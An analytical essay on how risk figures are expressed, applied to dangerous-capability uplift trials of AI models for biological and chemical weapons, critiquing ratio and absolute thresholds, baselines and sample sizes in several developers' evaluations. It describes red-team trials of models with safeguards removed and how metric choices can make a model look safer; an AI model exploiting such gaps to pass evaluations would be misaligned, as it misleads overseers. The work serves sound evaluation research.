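The best-documented fault is the "1 in X" effect, in which people tend to judge a probability as larger when it is written as "1 in 200" than as the equivalent "5 in 1,000". *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) reports seven experiments on such formats. Ancker and colleagues count 16 findings that show the effect and 6 that do not, and they rate the evidence as strong. In the COVID-19 study, "1 in x" raised the perceived risk by 30 points over a percentage, more than twice as much as "x in 1,000" did. The gap may shrink for rarer events, since there was weak evidence of a smaller difference at 0.1 percent, the lowest risk in that experiment.

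The 1-in-X effect seems to depend on the numerator being 1. Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, report that people find "1 in X" easier to visualise than an equivalent ratio, and that a ratio starting with 3 does not have the same effect. Readers may picture one particular victim. The effect may be weaker when the stakes are clear. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of the 1‐in‐X numerical format on choices*, tested choices with real incentives, and in one study the effect disappeared when they increased the difference in value between the options.

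"1 in X" also makes comparisons harder, because the denominator changes and a larger number means a smaller risk. Trevena and colleagues cite a national survey in which a quarter of Americans could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk, and about three-quarters could not convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage. Trevena and colleagues advise writers to avoid "1 in X" and keep the same denominator throughout. If AI raised a yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400, a writer could follow this advice by reporting "10 in 10,000" and "25 in 10,000". They also note that people understand small denominators more easily than large ones, but it is hard to keep the denominator both small and constant when events are rare.

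Readers may also focus on the numerator and ignore the denominator. In the clearest examples, which use pictures, people tend to think a 4 percent risk is larger when they see only four coloured figures than when they see the same four among 96 white ones. The evidence for written numbers is mixed. Ancker and colleagues mention a classic pair of experiments in which the numerator influenced people more than the denominator did, but four of five other findings on changed denominators showed no difference in perceived probability.

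This fault seems to contradict the "1 in X" effect, since someone who looks only at the numerator should find 5 in 1,000 more alarming than 1 in 200. The two findings probably conflict because people in numerator experiments usually compare two ratios side by side, while people in "1 in X" experiments usually see only one. A report that gives a risk with and without AI lets readers compare two figures, so they may be more prone to the numerator problem, while readers of a headline with a single figure are more prone to the "1 in X" effect.

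### A tree for weapons risk

A tree of counts can also describe a rare attack. The following numbers are invented.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| People with a science degree | 10,000,000 |
| Those able to do a dangerous laboratory task (1%) | 100,000 |
| Those who try in a given year (3 in 100 million of those able) | 0.003 |

The result is 0.003 attempts a year, or about one every 333 years. The tree has some of the advantages of the medical example. It shows where AI would enter the calculation and keeps the baseline visible. If AI doubled the share of graduates able to do the task, and the newly able were as likely to try as those already able, there would be 200,000 able graduates and 0.006 attempts a year, or about one every 167 years.

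The format becomes hard to use at the last step, because readers can easily imagine eight women with positive tests but not 0.003 of an attempt. To scale that up to three attempts, they would have to imagine an impossible world, with either 10 billion science graduates, which is more than the number of people alive, or 1,000 years in which nothing changed.

A more serious problem is that nobody has counted the cases. To explain natural frequencies, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe an imaginary doctor in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people in her lifetime and remembers which of them had a new disease. She also knows from her counts how much evidence she has, so she could work out how precise her estimate is. An analyst chose the figure "3 in 100 million", perhaps after asking experts. It has the same form as the doctor's counts, but no one has watched 100 million capable people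 for a year and seen three of them try, and the huge denominator does not reflect how much evidence there was. A laboratory trial could at least inform the 1 percent in the second step.

The experiments on natural frequencies also tested a different skill, because people had to reason backwards from a positive test to the chance of disease, whereas the weapons tree only requires multiplying forwards. The evidence applies more directly to problems such as screening an AI system's users. Suppose 10 of 10 million users plan an attack, and a filter flags 9 of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. About 100,000 innocent people would be flagged too, so a flagged user would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of planning an attack. Someone who knew only that the filter catches 90 percent of attackers could easily assume that most flagged users were dangerous.

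### Other ways to express a rare yearly risk

The simplest alternative to "0.003 of an attempt" is a yearly ratio such as "1 in 1,000 per year". It is short and states the period, but it is subject to the "1 in X" effect and is confusing beside a risk with a different denominator. "1 in 1,000" is easier to compare with "5 in 1,000" than with "1 in 200". Using a fixed denominator therefore removes the main objection to the format, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about where the number came from.

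A second option is to use a longer period. If the yearly chance stays at p, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 14% | 39% |

The argument for stating a small yearly risk over a longer period is that people face the risk every year and tend not to add it up. ORAU, a US consortium of universities, warns that tiny probabilities mount up faster than people realise. In two studies, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people saw more danger in a flood risk when it was stated over a longer period, such as 30 years, than over a single year. A flood is more likely in 30 years than in one, so this isn't necessarily a bias.

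The same rate of harm can also seem riskier when it is stated over a longer period. In *How to make a risk seem riskier*, 48 participants rated risks described as deaths per day or deaths per year, and the yearly figures seemed riskier. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that people respond to the size of the numerator.

Stating a risk over ten years instead of one may not be enough for very rare events. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, experiments on flood insurance suggest that presenting a 1 percent yearly risk as 10 percent over ten years could help, but that presenting 0.1 percent a year as 1 percent over ten years might not change behaviour. The school suggests that insurers could instead present the smaller risk as 18 percent over 200 years. The figure is correct, but few homeowners plan for 200 years, and a writer who can choose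 any period can make almost any risk look large.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also doubtful for AI, because models and safeguards change within months, and the number of people who want to misuse the models may too. A ten-year figure for one commercial model would include years in which its developer had probably withdrawn it. The figure makes more sense for a model whose files anyone can download and keep, although a newer model might soon matter more.

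A third option is to describe repeated years, for example with an average interval such as "one attempt in 333 years". Readers can easily misread this as a forecast that nothing will happen for three centuries. At a constant risk of 0.3 percent a year, there is about a 3 percent chance of an attempt in the first ten years and about a 37 percent chance of no attempt in 333 years.

Long intervals also seem to reassure people. Weinstein, Kolb and Goldstein (1996), in *Using Time Intervals Between Expected Events to Communicate Risk Magnitudes*, asked 705 homeowners about arsenic in drinking water. The risk of death was either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, in a town of 2,000 people or a city of 200,000. Some homeowners were also told how often a death would occur, which ranged from once in 3,500 years for the lower risk in the town to once every 4 months for the higher risk in the city. Adding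 the interval reduced the perceived threat in the town but not in the city. That reduction was nearly as large as the effect of a 100-fold difference in the actual risk.

Each resident's risk was the same whatever the size of the town, so the interval could mislead someone deciding whether to drink the water. The interval is useful to a government deciding how much to spend, which has more reason to care about total deaths. This is only one experiment, and Ancker and colleagues consider the evidence on time intervals too limited to support a conclusion.

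The repeated years can also be imagined versions of the same year instead of successive years, as in "of 1,000 imagined versions of next year, 3 contain an attempt". This avoids assuming that conditions stay the same for centuries. But the 1,000 years are imaginary, like the 100 million capable people in the tree, and the whole numbers can make a guess look like a record. Asking experts about imagined years may also produce different estimates from asking them for a percentage. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), people in Scotland gave lower and more varied estimates of avalanche risk when they answered with frequencies than with percentages. Just over half of those who used frequencies took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, compared with fewer than a fifth of non-experts who used the other formats.

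The last option is to compare the risk with a familiar one. Trevena and colleagues recommend giving patients this kind of context, such as the chance of dying from other major causes over the same ten years. However, Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that adding the chance of another event, such as a car accident, does not change how large a risk seems. People did perceive a higher risk when they saw it beside other risks on a logarithmic number line than when they read it as "1 in X", but the logarithmic scale may have caused this.

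Comparisons between weapons risk and everyday risks are also easy to get wrong. A driver's yearly chance of dying in a crash describes one person, while a yearly chance of attack describes an event that could happen anywhere in a country. Road deaths happen often enough for their rate to be measured, so the comparison may make the attack estimate seem more precise than it is. Even when the probabilities are comparable, the comparison leaves out severity, since a flood in one house and an attack that kills thousands can be equally likely.

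## How ratios and differences depend on the baseline

Neither a probability nor a test score can exceed 100 percent, so the baseline limits how much uplift a trial can show. If the baseline is p₀, the risk ratio can be at most 1 ÷ p₀ and the risk difference at most 1 − p₀. AI companies have set thresholds for dangerous uplift both as ratios and as differences, and whether a model reaches them depends partly on how well people do without the model.

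### A control group that scores 25 percent

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) is the safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two AI models released in May 2025. It describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had one of the models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric, a list of criteria that earn points.

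| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 points |

Before judging these results, Anthropic had concluded from a threat analysis that uplift of 5 times or more "(or raw uplift ≥ 0.8)" would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below both multiples. But when the control group averages 25 percent, a perfect score is only 4 times as high, so no model could have reached 5 times.

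| Control group's average | Largest possible ratio | Largest possible difference | Score needed for 2.8 times | Score needed for 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 95 points | 14% | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 90 points | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | 80 points | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 75 points | 70% | impossible |
| 40% | 2.5 | 60 points | impossible | impossible |

Once the control group averages more than about 36 percent, even a perfect score by the group using the model falls within the "acceptable" limit of 2.8 times the control group's score. Anything that raises the control group's score, such as an easier rubric, better-educated volunteers or a search engine with AI built in, therefore makes the model look safer.

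In its earlier card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic derived the multiples for a "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. To be conservative, it then applied similar limits to written plans, which are a much weaker test. But scores on written plans have less room to rise than real success rates. Hardly anyone without training could make such a weapon, so the real success rate could increase 5-fold or even 50-fold. A score that starts at 25 percent can at most quadruple, so the limit of 5 was not conservative.

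The ceiling did no harm here. Anthropic considered Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and released the model with them as a precaution. Opus 4 scored 63 percent, 7 points below the score that would have given a ratio of 2.8.

With such small groups, the ratio is also very uncertain. If the ± 13 is a margin of error for the control group's average, the true average could be as low as 12 percent or as high as 38. With the AI group's score held at 63 percent, the ratio would then be anywhere from 5.3 to 1.7, and the difference from 51 to 25 points. The ratio could therefore be above the danger threshold or well inside the acceptable range.

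Another way to report the trial is to count the plans that might have worked. Every participant made at least one critical failure, an error that would by itself make the plan fail, so the share of such plans was zero in every group. The difference between groups is therefore 0 percentage points, and the ratio is undefined.

### Whether "raw uplift" is a score or a difference

"Raw uplift ≥ 0.8" could mean a gain of 80 percentage points over the control group or an average score of 80 percent in the group with AI. Under the first meaning, the threshold was also impossible to meet, because a group that starts at 25 percent can gain at most 75 points.

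The card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that 0.8 refers to the score. In that card, Anthropic reports registering in advance "an 80% average score in the uplifted group" as a sign of the dangerous capability. It also took scores below 50 percent to suggest that several key steps were wrong. If 0.8 has the same meaning in the later card, the group using Opus 4 could have crossed the threshold by averaging 80 percent, which is 3.2 times the control group's average.

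On this reading, a model can meet one half of the threshold without meeting the other. It reaches a score of 80 percent before it reaches 5 times the baseline if the control group averages more than 16 percent, and after if the control group averages less. "Raw uplift" is a misleading name for a score, since a score includes whatever people could have done without the AI. If both groups averaged 80 percent, the uplift would be zero, but the model would still have crossed the threshold.

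### The argument for making the ratio the main measure

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report harmful uplift mainly as a ratio. They define uplift as U = HAI ÷ H, where HAI is how well people perform with the AI and H is how well they perform without it. They prefer a ratio because it is easy to understand, has no units and so can be compared across tasks, and becomes infinite when AI gives people an ability they did not have at all.

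Vaccaro and colleagues are only partly right to think that "five times better" lets people without specialist knowledge grasp the size of the effect. The phrase is easy to read, but U = 5 describes a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent as well as one from 20 to 100 percent. As in the medical experiments, readers who see only the ratio have to guess the baseline.

Ratios have no units, but that alone does not make them comparable. Vaccaro and colleagues say the ratio allows comparison across accuracy, items processed per minute and quality on a subjective scale. Accuracy stops at 100 percent and speed does not, so U = 5 may be impossible on a task measured by accuracy and ordinary on one measured by speed. On a subjective scale, the ratio depends on the lowest value, which is arbitrary. If graders use a scale from 1 to 5 and AI raises the average from 2 to 4, the ratio is 2. If they label the same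 five grades 0 to 4, the average rises from 1 to 3 and the ratio is 3, although the difference is still 2 grades.

Rubrics can cause the same problem. Suppose that 20 of the 100 points in the Opus 4 trial had been for basics that everyone got right. Without those points, the averages of 25 and 63 percent would become about 6 and 54 percent, and the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 8.6, although nobody's plan had changed. The choice of rubric also affected the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic first reported uplift of about 2.1 times for that model, from averages of 24 and 50 percent among outside participants and 27 and 57 percent among its own staff. After Deloitte updated its rubric, the figure fell to 1.53.

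### Scores and probabilities of success

A ratio of rubric scores can differ greatly from the ratio of success probabilities, because a score gives credit for each part of a plan, while an attack causes harm only if every necessary step works. For example, a task might have five necessary steps, and people might have a 25 percent chance of getting each one right without AI and a 63 percent chance with it. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent, without AI and 0.63⁵, or about 9.9 percent, with it. The average score is 2.5 times as high with AI, but complete success is about 100 times as likely.

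The score ratio can also overstate the increase in the chance of success. If nobody can complete one of the five steps, the chance of complete success is zero in both groups, however much the AI helps with the other four. The critical failures in the Opus 4 trial fit this pattern better. A score ratio of 2.53 could therefore accompany a huge increase in the chance of success or no increase at all, and a limit of 2.8 on the score ratio does not limit how much the chance of success can grow.

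Ratios of real probabilities are more useful because an analyst can apply the risk ratio for one necessary step to the whole threat chain if the other steps stay the same. Applying a ratio or a difference measured in one group to another group is harder. A ratio of 2.5 measured among novices cannot hold for experts who already succeed half the time, and a gain of 38 points cannot hold for people who already succeed 70 percent of the time, because both would put the success rate above 100 percent.

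### When nobody in the control group succeeds

When H is zero, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag" that should bring the highest level of scrutiny. Their example is a novice who could not complete a harmful task alone but can with a chatbot's instructions.

It is reasonable to give special weight to gains from a baseline of zero, since the trials are meant to detect people who go from harmless to capable. A gain of 1 percentage point might not attract attention, but it would be alarming if the true baseline were zero and millions of people had access to the model. However, a trial cannot show that the true baseline is zero. If 20 percent of people could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would still contain no successes about 11 percent of the time.

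Chance alone can also trigger a ratio-based flag in a small trial. Suppose the AI makes no difference and one of 20 volunteers would finish the task either way. If the volunteers are randomly split into two groups of ten, that person lands in the AI group half the time, and the ratio is then infinite because nobody in the other group succeeds. The ratio would still be infinite if all ten people in the AI group succeeded, although the difference would rise from 10 to 100 percentage points.

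The usual fix when nobody succeeds without AI is to add 0.5 to every cell of the results table, which gives a finite ratio that is hard to interpret. If 1 person in 10 succeeds with AI and nobody in a control group of 10 does, the adjusted ratio is 3. If 10 in 100 succeed with AI and nobody in a control group of 100 does, it is 21, even though the observed success rates are the same in both trials. A flag for "no successes without AI" is still useful as long as the number of successes and the size of each group appear next to it.

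The baseline also determines how large a trial must be. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give U ≥ 5 as an example. At a 5 percent significance level, the number of participants needed to detect a ratio of 5, by the usual approximate formula, varies widely with the baseline.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
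|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | about 30 |
| 1% | 5% | about 470 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 4,900 |

A trial with ten people per group can detect a fivefold effect only on tasks that many people complete without AI, and on those tasks the largest possible ratio is low.

### Amazon's rule of one-tenth of the scale

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, define material uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* as a "relative increase" in capability over what public tools allow. Their threshold, however, is an absolute difference. On at least one measure of plan quality, the gain must be statistically significant and at least 10 percent of the measure's range, which is 10 percentage points for an estimated probability or 1 point on an 11-point scale.

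Gupta and colleagues tried the rule on an unreleased model in a study where 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course, and people with much expertise in the field were not eligible. For each type of weapon, the researchers compared three groups of roughly 35 to 50 people.

| Group | First day | Second day |
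|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised it with the AI model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| AI only | Wrote a plan with the AI model | Did not take part |

Experts then graded every plan four to six times without knowing whether the AI had helped. Gupta and colleagues compared plans written with AI from the start to all first-day plans written without it, and each revised plan to its own first draft. They counted uplift as material only if the gain passed in both comparisons.

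Only the radiological plans met the rule. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. The AI helped with the operational side of the revised chemical weapons plans but not with the science. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when it was tested again.

The comparison of drafts has a weak baseline because nobody revised a plan without AI. The gain from the second day therefore includes the effect of extra time and second thoughts, which probably exaggerates how much the AI helped with revision. Requiring the gain to appear in new plans as well reduces this problem, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss.

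An absolute rule and a ratio can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. The table applies the size requirement of Amazon's rule and the multiples from Anthropic's 2025 trial to four results. It ignores statistical significance and the alternative threshold of 0.8. Only the third row comes from a real trial.

| Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference | By the multiples | By the 10-point rule |
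|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9 | 8 points | significant risk | not material |
| 2% | 12% | 6 | 10 points | significant risk | material |
| 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points | acceptable | material |
| 60% | 72% | 1.2 | 12 points | acceptable | material |

The top row shows the most worrying weakness of the absolute rule. If the figures were the chance that an attempted attack causes mass casualties, AI would make the expected harm per attempt nine times as high, yet the gain would still count as immaterial under the rule. The ratio is misleading at the bottom of the table, where people already do well without AI and even a large gain in points produces a small ratio.

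The rule also requires statistical significance, which Gupta and colleagues make harder to reach by correcting for the number of comparisons they make. Their Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are many. This guards against the false alarms that a study with so many measures would otherwise produce. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against relying on such strict corrections because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They want researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected results, which seems the better policy for decisions about safeguards, as opposed to scientific claims.

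Gupta and colleagues also use criteria that involve no control group. One checks whether the experts' average estimates of the AI-assisted plans' chances of success exceed a threshold based on the record of real attempts. The chemical plans exceeded this threshold for mass casualties, with an estimate of 11 percent, even though the comparison with the control groups had found no material uplift. A plan can be dangerous without the AI having made it so, so exceeding the threshold is not enough to show that the AI raised the risk.

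### Counting failures instead of successes

Anthropic reported errors instead of a ratio of scores for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it described in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures. The company would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures, 10 percent of the total.

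The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Each possible failure is a gate that a protocol either passes or fails, so the same result can also be stated as the average number of gates passed.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 35% fewer | 2.3 fewer |
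| Gates passed out of 18 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 20% more | 2.3 more |

A writer could stress the improvement with "35 percent fewer critical failures" or play it down with "20 percent more gates passed". The absolute change is 2.3 gates, or about 13 percentage points, either way. The odds ratio is also symmetric, since the odds of passing a gate are 1.84 times as high with Mythos Preview and the odds of failing one are 1 ÷ 1.84, or 0.54, times as high.

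Near the top of a scale, comparing failures can show more than comparing successes. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most public multiple-choice benchmarks on biological risk have rapidly become saturated, with AI systems scoring close to the maximum. If one model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and its successor 99 percent, the ratio of correct answers is only 1.1, but the successor makes one-tenth as many errors. The fall in errors is more informative when any error makes the whole task fail. On the five-step task used earlier, raising the chance of success at each step from 90 to 99 percent would raise the chance of complete success from 59 to 95 percent.

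The benchmark of 1.8 failures is an absolute level, like Amazon's criterion for the success of plans, so it does not depend on the control group. The control group was six people who had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better. But the model would still have met the benchmark if the internet-only group had also averaged fewer than 1.8 failures.

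An average is also an awkward summary when a single critical failure ruins a protocol. If every participant made one critical failure, the average would be 1.0, which meets the benchmark although no protocol would work. If half the participants made none and the other half made eight each, the average would be 4.0, which misses the benchmark although half the protocols have no critical failures. In the actual trial, the best Mythos Preview protocol had two critical failures, so nobody produced a complete one. A report on such a trial should therefore give the number of protocols without critical failures as well as the average.

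The percentage also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures in a previous trial, compared with 6.6 for people using its successor. Mythos Preview therefore reduced failures by 35 percent relative to the successor but by 23 percent relative to Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the other groups had three, so some of the gap may be due to the schedule rather than the models.

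Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human participant, which is the "AI alone" condition that Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to include. These protocols averaged 4.0 failures. The model added a lot compared with the internet baseline, but the biologists added nothing detectable to what the model did alone. Five runs are too few to tell 4.0 from 4.3, but the result suggests that the biologists corrected few of the model's mistakes.

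### What the AI is compared with

"Without AI" has become hard to define, and developers now use several baselines. In its May 2025 and April 2026 cards, Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. Reflection, which makes open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), compares its model with similar models already available.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Main weakness |
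|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 | How much has AI changed what people can do since then? | Fewer and fewer people work with only those tools, so the baseline becomes harder to measure |
| Internet only | What does the model add to ordinary search? | Search engines now include AI, so the control group improves over time |
| A rival's open model | What does one more release add? | The baseline rises with each release, so a series of small gains can go unnoticed |

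The same test score can look alarming or harmless depending on what it is compared with. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's Beam model answers 61 percent of questions correctly on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. That is about twice the reference figure of 31 percent, which is above the median score of expert biologists, but only 0.3 percentage points above the score of the next-best open model.

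Reflection also used a rival model as the baseline in a human trial. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, another open-weight model. They had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, with no help except the model. Graders scored the plans out of 100.

| Group | Average score | Median score | People who scored zero |
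|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 0.4 | 0 | 9 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 0 | 8 of 10 |

The averages differ by 6.2 points, or by a factor of about 16. Nearly all of the gap comes from one person in the Kimi K3 group, who scored 56. Without that person, the group's average would be about 1.1, the difference 0.7 points, and the ratio about 3. Reflection acknowledges that the sample is small and the result is not statistically significant, and treats the result as slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3.

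Its other conclusion, that neither model gives novices material uplift, needs more support than the trial provides. The trial had no internet-only group, so it did not measure either model's uplift over the internet. The many zeros suggest that most such novices make no progress in five hours. But one of the ten Kimi K3 users scored 56, and with so small a group, the true share of people who could do as well might be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

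Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense when a developer is deciding whether to release it. If people can already download Kimi K3, nobody can take it back, and withholding a weaker model would do little to stop an attacker. Reflection calls this a marginal risk framework, and the aim is for a release not to add risk beyond what already exists.

Small relative increases compound. Suppose 2 percent of novices can do a dangerous task, and ten developers in turn release open models that each raise the success rate by 10 percent over the previous model.

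| Release | Success rate | Ratio to previous model | Gain over previous model | Ratio to original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.2% | 1.1 | 0.20 points | 1.1 |
| 5th | 3.2% | 1.1 | 0.29 points | 1.6 |
| 10th | 5.2% | 1.1 | 0.47 points | 2.6 |

If ten successive releases each multiply the success rate by 1.1, every developer could accurately report that its model added little, yet together the releases would multiply the rate by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. After 17 such releases, the rate would be more than 5 times the original. A trial would need more than 130,000 people in each group to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 2.2 percent, so in practice each developer would find no significant difference. About 900 people per group would be enough to detect the whole rise from 2 to 5.2 percent.

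A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but much of the uplift measured against it may already be available from older models. A developer in 2026 that compares its model with the tools of 2023 therefore learns little about what would happen if it held the new model back. The two comparisons inform different decisions, and a developer could report both by including three groups in one trial: one with only the internet, one with the best model already available, and one with the new model. The internet group would still need a search engine without AI answers to stay comparable over the years.

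### Thresholds in words

Anthropic defines its newer thresholds by what a model can do, without a multiple like 2.8 or 5. The company adopted a new version of its safety policy in February 2026, and its system cards now assess two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says a model meets CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model meets CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon with that potential.

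Thresholds stated in words avoid the ceiling, but they don't specify how large the effect must be. In April, when CB-2 still used the phrase "significant help", Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading many models already gave such help towards new weapons, simply by making people more productive. The wording in the June card is narrower, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to the policy.

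Individual tests still have numerical benchmarks, but these no longer decide the outcome. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks with a benchmark of 0.80. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers and still treated the model as meeting CB-1, partly because it had not ruled out CB-1 for weaker models. It judged that Mythos 5 did not meet CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same two conclusions for Mythos 5.1 in September.

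The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise that used specialists with AI as the baseline. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Every team had Mythos 5, so Anthropic was testing whether AI removes the advantage of expertise, which is closer to what CB-2 describes than a gap between people with and without AI.

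Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. If the teams' 16 hours count as two working days, they were about 36 times as fast. If the estimate refers to one person's work, each two-person team spent four working days in total and was about 18 times as fast. Nobody did the task without AI, so both calculations use a baseline guessed by experts who had just read the finished work.

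Thresholds defined in words also leave a wide range of cases in which a developer acts without having decided that a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic restricted access to advanced biology in the public version of Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model did not meet CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 proposal, suggests adding levels between CB-1 and CB-2 that depend on how far AI reduces particular bottlenecks. Each level would need its own baseline, because removing a bottleneck that stops 99 percent of people could increase success up to a hundredfold, while removing one that stops half of them could at most double it.

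## Trials of AI help in biology, stated both ways

In most of the trials described so far, AI companies tested their own models on written plans. The largest public trial of AI help in a working laboratory, run by the nonprofit Active Site, found almost no difference between people with and without AI. A study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio used many of the same models and reported that AI made novices about four times as accurate on written and coding tasks. These results differ partly because they are given in different units, but more because the tasks were different.

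### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial. An LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind chatbots. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each of them four hours of training in using AI. It then randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus AI.

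From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus, using low-risk materials. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

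The AI group could use the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The group gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks.

In the internet group, 5 of 76 people (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) in the AI group. The AI group's success rate was 21 percent lower in relative terms (a risk ratio of 0.79) and 1.4 percentage points lower in absolute terms (the risk difference). With two more successes, the AI group's rate would have been 18 percent higher than the internet group's.

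The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. For the difference, Hong and colleagues use Newcombe's method, which starts from a range for each group's success rate. The ranges are 2.0 to 12.6 percent with AI and 2.8 to 14.5 percent without it. The method then combines the distances between each observed rate and the ends of its range:

Lower limit: −1.4 − √[(5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²] ≈ −9.9 points

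Upper limit: −1.4 + √[(12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²] ≈ +6.9 points

These intervals come from the same nine successes but give different impressions. The relative interval, from a quarter to 2.6 times, suggests that the trial found out very little. The absolute interval, from 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher, seems to rule out any large effect, although a gain of 7 points would double the success rate.

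The choice of unit also affects whether the trial contradicted expectations. Before the results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, a ratio of 2.25 and a gain of 15 points. The predicted ratio lies inside the trial's interval for the ratio, but the predicted gain lies far outside the interval for the gain. The forecasters were wrong about the gain, partly because they expected a baseline nearly twice as high as the real one, but they could have been right about the ratio.

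The low baseline also left the trial with too few successes to detect moderate effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for a rise from 18.8 to 40.4 percent. They estimate that, with the baseline they found, the trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise from 6.6 to about 17 percent.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
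|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
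| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

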